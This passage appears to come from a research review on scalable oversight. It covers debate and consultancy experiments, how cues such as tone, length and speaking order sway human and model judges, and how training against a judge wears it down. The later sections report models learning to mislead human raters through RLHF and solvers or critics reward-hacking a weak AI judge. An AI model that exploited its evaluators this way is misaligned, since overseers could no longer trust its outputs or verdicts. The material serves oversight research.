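The two possible outcomes in this example must still average 80%, because a judge who expects to be surer after the next round should already be surer now. A round's value depends on how far it might move the judge in either direction. For a judge at 50%, a round is worthwhile if it will probably lead to at least 63% confidence in one of the answers. For a judge at 90%, a four-in-five chance of rising to 95% and a one-in-five chance of falling to 70% is worth 0.06 bits, just enough to justify the round. Above about 99.5%, even a round that settled the question completely would gain too little to be worthwhile.

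The penalty for another round is therefore low, so a judge who followed the rule would stop while still in doubt only if the advocates seemed to have little more to offer. In feedback sessions, the participants likewise advised judges to consider ending an uninformative session even if their confidence was still low.

### What the rounds delivered

Michael and colleagues measured how much information human judges gained per round. They took the change in the probability the judges gave to the true answer between the start and the end, and divided it by the number of rounds.

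| Advocates and format | Average number of rounds | Gain per round, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 4.2 | 0.01 |

Only human debate gained more per round than the 0.05-bit penalty for each round. Over 2.7 rounds, it gained about a quarter of a bit, and the penalty offset more than half of that.

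These figures understate what the judges learned, because overconfidence lowers them. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time. If they had stated 74% confidence in every verdict, they would have gained 0.17 bits per session, or about 0.04 per round instead of 0.01. The same calculation for human debate gives about 0.14 per round instead of 0.09. So consultancy judges learned something from their four rounds, but lost most of the benefit by becoming overconfident.

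An average per round is also a poor guide to how much the last round added or the next one would add. The opening statements may supply most of the information, and a third round could then add much less than 0.09 bits. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments with model judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

### Stopping too soon

Some judges stopped early even though the penalty for another round was so small. Of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, 25% lasted only one round. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, before either advocate could respond to the new reasoning. The figures for consultancies with a wrong verdict were 8% and 4%. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of another round discouraged judges from continuing, although judges were paid by the hour regardless of their score and so lost no money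 in a longer session.

One of their transcripts, hand-picked as an illustration, shows what a judge can miss. The question was why a Russian spy in a story sold weapons to some Cubans. The true answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the true answer only 30%, complaining that its advocate hadn't mentioned the weapons. The advocate replied that the quotation had mentioned them, and the judge apologised and moved to 60%. In the next round, the honest advocate showed that the spy framed the Cubans after the friendly conversation the other side was quoting, and the judge ended at 99%. The first 30 points of the increase came after the advocate corrected the judge's misreading, which no opening statement could have anticipated.

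The 25% is weak evidence about stopping early because it represents only about six of roughly two dozen wrong debate verdicts. It also needs comparing with the share of right verdicts that came after one round. If that share was also a quarter, judges who stopped after one round were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Michael and colleagues' analysis does not break accuracy down by round, so it can't show whether early verdicts were wrong more often.

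Even a full breakdown would be hard to interpret, because judges chose when to stop. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, and that judges are right on 90% of these after one round, feel sure and stop. On the hard half, they would be right 55% of the time after one round, but they continue and reach 65% after three. Three-round debates would then look less accurate than one-round debates, even though the extra rounds raised accuracy on the hard questions by ten points. The bias could also run the other way if careless judges stop early, which would make long debates look better than they are. The same ambiguity applies to the data that Recchia and colleagues examined, in which longer conversations with a chatbot were associated with wrong answers.

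An experimenter could avoid the problem by randomly choosing how many rounds each judge will see, or by asking for a verdict after every round and then randomly choosing whether to continue. In both cases, the judges who hear more do not differ systematically from those who hear less.

Michael and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard for practical use, which is to make judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. This takes little extra work and ensures that somebody can respond to the judge's latest reasoning. It could also do harm by giving the dishonest side another chance to persuade a judge who is already right, so it needs its own test.

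Alternatively, the advocates could decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues tried this in pilot debates, letting the advocates take turns until both agreed to end. Some of these debates became repetitive because advocates weren't sure whether they had already answered a point. Others ended too soon because the honest advocate, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the case would look to someone who hadn't. These trials were informal, but they suggest that even well-meaning advocates may be bad at telling when the judge has heard enough.

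### The judge's questions

A judge who takes part in the debate can clear up such confusions by asking questions. In those pilots the judge could not speak, and basic misunderstandings often went uncorrected, so Michael and colleagues gave the judge a turn in every round.

Their participants found that some questions worked better than others. A consultant asked for evidence in favour of the other answer can reply that there is none. Asking for evidence against it is harder to evade, because an honest consultant should be able to supply some. Judges also learned to ask for the lines around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. A dishonest consultant who has to explain a passage they didn't choose may contradict themselves. Judges also described how the other answer might be true and watched how the consultant tried to disprove it.

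Khan and colleagues tested the value of questions more directly, with AI advocates and human judges. Some judges read a finished three-round debate, while others could comment or ask a question between rounds. The two groups were equally accurate. This surprised the researchers, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

Part of the explanation may be that the opponent in a debate already does the questioning, and does it better because it can see the story and identify the passage the other side is leaving out, which the judge can only guess at. The judges also had only two chances to speak. Their questions couldn't help when the honest model failed to find the right quotation, which was the most common fault in the debates they got wrong. Unanswered questions contributed to only 5% of those errors.

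Questions should matter more in consultancy, where only the judge can ask them. Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference there either, but they did not test consultancy without questions. In the finished consultancies that judges read, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant, so the result suggests only that people's questions were about as useful as the model's.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters in debates on 400 questions, then gave the transcripts to several language-model judges. All the judges were less accurate than with debates that had no questioning. The debaters still had to stay within their word limit, so answering a poor question may have left less room for evidence.

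### Up to six rounds, with model judges

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds, from one to six, but only with model judges. These judges did best after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as the debate went on, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round.

In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Judges became less willing to accept the consultant's answer whether it was true or false, but the drop was larger for false answers. Khan and colleagues suspect that the model asking the questions made the judge less deferential as the conversation continued.

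They suggest two possible reasons why debate didn't show the same improvement. The dishonest debater may become more persuasive over time, and the honest one often chose poor quotations or repeated earlier ones. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated the debaters' draft arguments, it favoured the dishonest side's drafts less in each successive round, which fits badly with the first explanation. So later rounds may add little for a strong judge, while weaker judges lose track of a longer transcript.

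The repetition would limit human judges too, since they can learn little from a round with no new evidence. A longer debate could also make some human mistakes worse. Judges missed or misread something in 25% of the mistaken human verdicts on debates, and the debate was hard to follow in 9%.

On the other hand, human judges were more accurate than models throughout this study and seemed better at using what the advocates gave them. Of the 16 judges (out of 21) who answered a survey, none reported usually deciding after the first round, and seven thought that more than three rounds would be useful. But people can't easily tell whether another round would improve their verdicts or only increase their confidence in them. The judges in Carro and colleagues' group chats became more confident without becoming more accurate.

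The debaters' skill may matter more than whether the judge is a human or a model. In Michael and colleagues' study, only 3% of the text that human debaters quoted was repeated, whereas GPT-4 often repeated quotations. A fourth round between two skilled people is therefore likely to add more new material than a fourth round between two copies of GPT-4. Neither study randomly assigned human judges to shorter and longer debates, so the effect of extra rounds on human judges who can't see the source has not been measured.

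More rounds could also fail to help when neither side can locate the mistake in an argument. Michael and colleagues describe physics debates run by Barnes and Christiano in 2020, in which a dishonest advocate could build a long argument with many parts. Both sides knew it was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. Further rounds would then add complexity without exposing it. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their own debates about short stories, where a quotation could often settle a dispute.

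### Letting the advocates change their minds

Extra rounds in a debate are limited because neither advocate may concede, so an advocate who has heard a decisive objection must use the next round to argue around it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the fixed sides. Two models that disagree about a question read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

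All the judges and consultants in their experiment were language models. The consultants answered difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two similar collections, and Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions that exactly one consultant in a pair answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the consultants. The table gives average accuracy for each pair of consultants.

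| How the model judge reached an answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| After reading two separate cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| After a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| After joint resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the better consultant's own answers | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

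Joint resolution beat debate by 13 points overall. Debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random, and worse than two long cases written without any exchange. The five turns of adversarial replies seem to have made these weak judges less accurate.

Always taking the stronger consultant's answer would have done slightly better still. But that comparison is a little unfair to joint resolution, because it assumes the judge knows which model to trust. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions chosen so that each consultant was right about half the time. Across the twelve combinations of judge, consultants and question set, average accuracy was then about 59% for joint resolution and 42% for debate. Always following either consultant would have given about 50%, so the models did resolve some disagreements correctly in joint resolution.

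The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost no effect on the outcome. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. With GPT-4o and Claude, the consultants agreed on a false answer in about two in five cases, and the judge accepted these answers at nearly the same rate as true ones.

The consultants' stated confidence would not have been a warning either. Jiang and colleagues scored "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, so a model that always claimed it would get a squared error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The average errors were between 0.07 and 0.14 for right answers and between 0.41 and 0.55 for wrong ones, so the models must have claimed high confidence most of the time whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o also switched answers in 86% of its moves, towards the truth somewhat more often than away from it, so another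 model's agreement with it is weak evidence that either is right.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that joint resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated. The proof assumes that a judge with no ability picks at random between the two debaters' answers, whatever they have written. This ignores a weak judge's ability to recognise a refutation it could not have produced, which debate relies on. The advantage disappeared with more capable model judges. For GPT-4o and Claude, joint resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judge and about three points behind with the stronger ones.

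The method also assumes that both consultants are trying to give the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate would be just as vulnerable to dishonest models, but the human debates suggest otherwise. One side always defended a false answer in those debates, yet judges chose the correct one 84% of the time because the other side had a strong incentive to expose the falsehood. Two dishonest models that are free to agree could end the discussion after one turn, leaving the judge with no objection to consider.

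## Fluent style, confident tone and speaking order

Reading more of a debate helps a judge only if the judge responds to the arguments. Judges may also respond to an advocate's vocabulary or tone, the length of the arguments, or which side speaks first. If they do so because they read in a hurry, careful reading should fix the problem.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, the effect of a message depends on how much thought people give it. People who want to be right and can assess the arguments find strong arguments much more convincing than weak ones. People who lack the motivation, knowledge or time rely more on cues that take little effort to use, such as how expert the speaker sounds or how many reasons there seem to be.

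For a judge, the theory predicts that more thought will increase discrimination and weaken the pull of such cues. But it also predicts little benefit for a judge who can't assess the arguments, however hard they try. (Salerno and colleagues' mock juries tested the same theory.)

### Rewriting one side of a debate

Liu and colleagues used their debates about four short detective stories to test how cues affect human judges. The false side always accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Two AI advocates each set out the facts, made an accusation and gave a rebuttal. The judges read these six speeches but not the story.

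The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Early framing (anchoring): the advocate kept returning to a fact from its opening speech and weighed everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the advocate used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as claiming that only two explanations were possible.
- Jargon: the advocate described ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
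- Length: the advocate added a second reason, with its own facts and explanation.

They rewrote the true side in half of these debates and the false side in the other half. The 369 participants each judged one debate for $4.50, plus 50 cents if they identified the culprit.

Rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant, since only about 75 people judged each kind of rewrite. Length was also the only change that gave judges an extra reason to believe the advocate, so some of that shift may have been sensible.

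The 8.6 points are half the difference between two groups. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's case had been rewritten, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker's had. In the original debates they chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, so rewriting the first speaker's case didn't make judges choose it more often. Only 72 people judged the original debates, so their preference for the first speaker may be chance.

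Going by the published counts, judges accepted the rewritten side roughly 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and 57% when it accused the innocent suspect, so their discrimination was only about three points. They were right about half the time, with or without the rewriting. These debates were very hard to judge, so even careful readers may have had little besides the cues to go on. The same rewriting might matter less in a debate that a quotation can settle.

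The study's design limits how far the result applies to debate. Liu and colleagues had screened the rewritten debates with six model judges, so 8.6 points is the effect of rewriting that had already worked on a model. By the same measure, the six models shifted by about 25 points, though the selection inflates that figure. Liu and colleagues also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the fallacies or put the jargon into plain words, although an advocate in a real debate would have good reason to.

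The experiment can't show whether more time would help, because no judges were randomly assigned to read for longer. Judges had to open the speeches in order, and a countdown stopped them from skipping ahead, but the countdowns added up to only 61 to 83 seconds per debate. All judges could read for longer than that.

### Judges who noticed something

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the 297 who had read a rewritten debate, 88 correctly identified the rewritten side. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other 209.

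This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Noticing the rewriting may have made judges more sceptical, or judges who had already rejected a speaker may have been more likely to call that speaker biased. People's reports of bias also weren't very informative, since 49% reported some in the original debates and 55% in the rewritten ones.

The 88 were also no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). Distrusting the rewritten side doesn't help on average if that side is right half the time. To become more accurate, a judge has to discount the jargon but still weigh the underlying argument properly.

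Experience didn't clearly protect judges either. Those who said they knew the particular technique followed the rewritten side as often as those who didn't. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Among 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is also a correlation, and it comes mostly from one story, in which the thief's heels had left marks in a bedroom carpet. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the others (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone relied on it. So telling judges to look for physical evidence may help only when the decisive clue is physical.

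### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of position, because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. However, they never changed the order within a story, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap. The table uses the judges who explained their verdicts.

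| Story | Side that spoke first | Judges who were right | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | True | 72% | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | True | 66% | 66% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | False | 51% | 49% |
| Missing briefcase | False | 29% | 71% |

Judges favoured the first speaker in three of the four stories. They may prefer whoever speaks first, or the first speaker may have had the more convincing case in those three. Four stories are too few to tell which explanation is right, and each story would need to be run with the speakers in both orders.

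A year earlier, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had found the opposite with a model judge. Four models debated 145 moral and opinion questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy.

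The second speaker's success may not be a bias. In those debates, the second speaker could read and answer each of the opponent's speeches, and the opponent couldn't answer the second speaker's last one. A judge convinced by an unanswered objection is responding to an argument, even if the format gave one side an unfair chance to make it. But the second speaker also had the last word in Liu and colleagues' debates, and human judges still tended to choose the first. The two experiments used different kinds of judges and different subject matter, so they don't show that people and models have opposite tendencies. Models also differ from one another. In the later study by the same group, Llama-3.1-8B was far more accurate when the true case came first.

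An experimenter can control for speaking order without knowing whether it helps to go first or last. If both advocates write each speech before seeing the other's, either speech can be shown first. A model can then judge the debate in both orders, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Human judges remember what they have read, so it is better to show each order to half of them. This stops order from favouring one side overall, though it can still sway an individual verdict.

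### Confident answers

People who rate AI answers for training usually see no debate, so nobody challenges a confident mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects such raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions then marked each answer for errors, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

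| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors least often in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. A model trained on these ratings would learn to sound confident, and the crowdworkers' error counts would make it look as if the model were becoming more accurate.

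The researchers' percentages are less certain than they look because they are based on only about 14 errors in 57 authoritative answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the authoritative answers that a few disputed cases wouldn't change the conclusion.

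The task left little time for careful checking. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for examining two answers for seven kinds of error, and were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Since median pay was over £13 an hour, a typical pair of answers took less than three minutes. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people working at this speed should rely on tone, but Hosking and colleagues did not compare them with a slower group.

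They did find that a general impression can affect judgements of fact. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

People do better when the answers they compare don't differ in tone. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) generated pairs of similar answers and planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair. Human annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers their accuracy to 72%. The tasks are too different to calculate how much a confident tone lowers accuracy, but this result suggests that crowdworkers' failures with authoritative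 answers weren't only due to an inability to find mistakes.

### Long answers

Length is harder to classify as a cue, because a longer answer may really be more complete. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared pairs of answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the results can hardly separate a preference for quality from a preference for length.

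To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, but replaced the weaker answer in each with a new version that was longer than the better one. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Suppose that being longer adds L to the better answer's win rate, that being shorter subtracts the same amount, and that all its other merits add Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

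which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length would account for about two thirds of the original advantage, and at equal length the better answer would win only 57% of the time. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers may have responded to quality a fair amount or hardly at all.

The calculation assumes that the new weak answers were no better than the old ones, but the additional words may have included useful analysis. Yang and colleagues therefore don't claim that the lawyers were biased towards length. There is some evidence, though, that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. The better answer won 64% of the time when its length advantage was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If the content of the extra text had mattered, a larger gap should probably have made more difference.

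The lawyers also worked quickly, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about six minutes for the three comparisons in a task. The differences in length suggest that the three answers totaled roughly 4,500 words, which would take 18 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so many of the lawyers must have skimmed.

Style can also affect people's overall preference when they rate the details similarly. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated a human's and an AI's annotations similarly sentence by sentence, but preferred the AI's overall. The researchers attributed this to the AI's clearer style and structure, though they didn't vary style to test it.

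### Would more effort help?

Yang and colleagues also had the lawyers score answers one at a time against a detailed list of criteria. This took a median of 4.7 minutes per answer, more than twice as long as a comparison. Yet the supposedly better answer got the higher score only 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

The slower method did worse, at 54%, but much of the quick comparisons' lead may have come from length, since they would have achieved 57% at equal length. The criteria may also have left out the qualities that Yang and colleagues had varied, and a longer review does not make judges more accurate if it directs their effort to the wrong features.

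Criteria can at least change what judges pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who had first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than did the scores of people who hadn't. That could help if the checks are accurate, but when a confident tone hides the errors, the judge's first impression may influence each item on the checklist too.

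The elaboration likelihood model fits most of these results, since it predicts that hurried crowdworkers and skimming lawyers will rely on tone and length. Liu and colleagues' experiment fits less well. Under the model, careful readers should catch a fallacy more easily than they can resist jargon, and experienced debaters should be harder to sway, but the experiment found neither effect. Its estimates were too imprecise to count strongly against the model. The model is also hard to refute with data like these, because anyone can explain a cue's influence afterwards by saying that the judges didn't think enough.

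A proper test would randomly assign judges to shorter or longer reading times and check whether the shift toward the rewritten side shrinks with more time. If extra time halved the 8.6-point shift, detecting the change reliably would take more than 4,000 people judging one debate each. Giving some judges the original story would also help, because otherwise those with more time would only be rereading the same six speeches.

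## When the advocate is trained to win the judge's approval

Liu and colleagues' speeches contained jargon and fallacies because the researchers asked for them. A model can learn such tactics in training without being asked, because training makes anything that wins approval more common, including tricks nobody has thought of. A judge who does well against today's advocates may therefore do badly against advocates that have had thousands of chances to find that judge's weak points.

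Slow reviewers are a useful check on a model trained with quick ratings partly because the model was never trained to win their approval. If developers start rewarding models for satisfying slow reviewers, the check becomes weaker.

### How selection wears down a judge

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true cases and a smaller share f of false ones. The advocate writes N drafts, each with an independent chance of success, and submits one that the judge will accept if there is one. A false case fails only when every draft fails, so the judge accepts it with probability

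1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

The table compares two invented judges, a quick one with f = 10% and a slow one with f = 2%.

| Drafts | True cases accepted | False cases accepted, quick judge | Accuracy, quick judge | False cases accepted, slow judge | Accuracy, slow judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 85% | 2% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 34% | 83% | 8% | 96% |
| 16 | 100% | 81% | 59% | 28% | 86% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.9% | 50% | 73% | 64% |

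With one draft, the judges look about equally accurate. It takes more drafts to mislead the slow judge, but only about five times as many. The slow judge's accuracy also rises before it falls, because the first few extra drafts mostly help the advocate explain true answers. A developer who tested only up to four drafts would conclude that selection was improving the verdicts.

Real training adjusts the model instead of choosing among drafts, and drafts are never fully independent. The harm depends mostly on whether a draft for a false case has a small chance of fooling the judge or no chance at all. If no wording could fool the judge, selecting for approval does no harm. A judge who has found the deciding passage may be impossible to fool, but one who has only spent an extra hour with the advocate's argument probably isn't. An opponent may also help, since it can search for the best rebuttal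 as hard as the advocate searches for the best argument.

### Raters before and after training

The most direct evidence from human judges is in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people rate the output of models before and after RLHF. For reading questions from QuALITY, 35 raters had three minutes per item to consult the passage, read the model's answer and argument, and choose between two answers. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

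The reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One imitated the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges, who had no time limit. The other imitated the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Change in approval |
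|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, unhurried verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

Pull rose, but the figures show that discrimination fell too. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, we can use the changes in approval and in errors to work out how many more right and wrong outputs raters accepted. Out of every 100 outputs, they accepted about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones in the first row, 8 more wrong ones and 1 more right one in the second, and 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones in the third.

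The raters seem to have tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions with both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Because they used nearly all the time allowed, the experiment can't show what effect a longer limit would have had.

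One example suggests that whether more time would help raters depends on how they spend it. A wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. It would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing four tests drawn at random from that set. The model had learned to pass simple tests, so one difficult test would probably have helped the rater more than another ten simple ones.

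Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they call their evidence "not comprehensive". In a forum post with the same title as their paper, they say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

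Another reason for caution is that Wen and colleagues list the reading model's input as the question and the answer options, without the passage. A model that can't see the passage has little way to improve its answers, but it can get better at inventing support for them, and the trained model did invent evidence. Some improvement must still have been possible, because the model gave more correct answers when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers also rose much less with that reward.

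The experiment in the first row came closest to training a model against slow human judges. Errors rose more there than with the chatbot users' preferences, but this doesn't show that slow verdicts are easier to exploit. Khan and colleagues' judges had plenty of time but couldn't read the story. The model also trained against an imitation of their verdicts, and that imitation may have made mistakes the judges would not have made.

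### Persuasive advocates with and without an opponent

Khan and colleagues tested selection on model judges. They built 20 debaters from four language models, varying how many drafts they selected each argument from and whether the model revised its drafts after criticism. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of the same debater more accurately when that debater was more persuasive, but it was less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

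The result for consultants follows partly from arithmetic. Arnesen, Rein and Michael note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the strongest consultants persuaded this judge more than 90% of the time. When consultants persuade the judge 90% of the time, accuracy can't exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit because one side's gain is the other's loss. Accuracy depends instead on which side gains more from selection, and in these debates the side with the true answer gained more.

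Khan and colleagues suggest why selecting more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Earlier training had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for false answers. The same should apply to debaters, unless the opponent's arguments make new deceptions less effective.

It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from persuasion. The underlying language model best predicted how persuasive a debater was, and a more capable model is probably also better at finding the right quotation. Judges' accuracy did rise when the same model had more drafts to choose from, but Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous for the strongest models.

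"Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy" describes an experiment in which the advocates were trained, again with a model judge. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was first trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, because the untrained version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. The advocate was a much smaller model, Llama3-8B, which argued about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. At each turn it wrote two versions of a speech, and training made it favour the version that left the judge more confident in the advocate's side at the end.

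Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Consultancy training raised the rate at which the judge accepted the consultant's answer from 36% to 50%, but accuracy didn't improve, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same.

The two models also learned to quote the story differently. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of it as before. The consultant quoted 70% less, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to a different, untrained model judge. Success with the first judge correlated strongly with success with the second for debaters (0.98) but much less for consultants (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned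 what worked on one particular judge.

Rebuttals contributed surprisingly little. Averaged over all stages of training, accuracy depended more on how the judge saw the two cases.

| What the model judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither answering the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

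Most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare both cases. One-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttals, produced verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. An opponent may still matter during training, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one. But the advocate here was a small model facing a much more capable judge, and oversight will be hardest when the advocate is more capable than the judge.

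### A weak judge and a stronger advocate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether the final answers were right. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and was rewarded with the remaining share.

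The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell when it trained without a critic. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the solver stayed near its best accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic (debate) and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues care more about stability than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

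Training the solver alone also shortened the judge's written assessments from about 3,000 words to 500 and made them more superficial. The solver had in effect learned to write answers that the judge examined less. The human raters in Wen and colleagues' study showed no such drop in effort.

Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to hurrying the judge, by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this weakened judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge supervised training almost as well as the standard judge did with a critic alone. The standard judge gained nothing from the solver's reply.

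Extra rounds did not help the weaker model judges in Khan and colleagues' study, perhaps because the debaters repeated themselves. The solver here, by contrast, was trained specifically to answer its critic. The word limits also kept the extra exchange short.

Models continued to exploit the judge in debate. The critic learned to win with misleading objections as well as sound ones, particularly against the weakened judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, although this can leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think training with debate will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate but critics exploited the judge more and more.

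In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics. One critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. Another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, improved only slowly. An advocate who knows the truth may still struggle to convince a weak judge of it.

The comparison with the solver alone isn't entirely even. To keep debate training stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions. Slower training could explain some of the delay in exploitation. It is less likely to explain the benefit of the extra reply, which appeared in a comparison between two versions of debate.

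### An opponent as a brake

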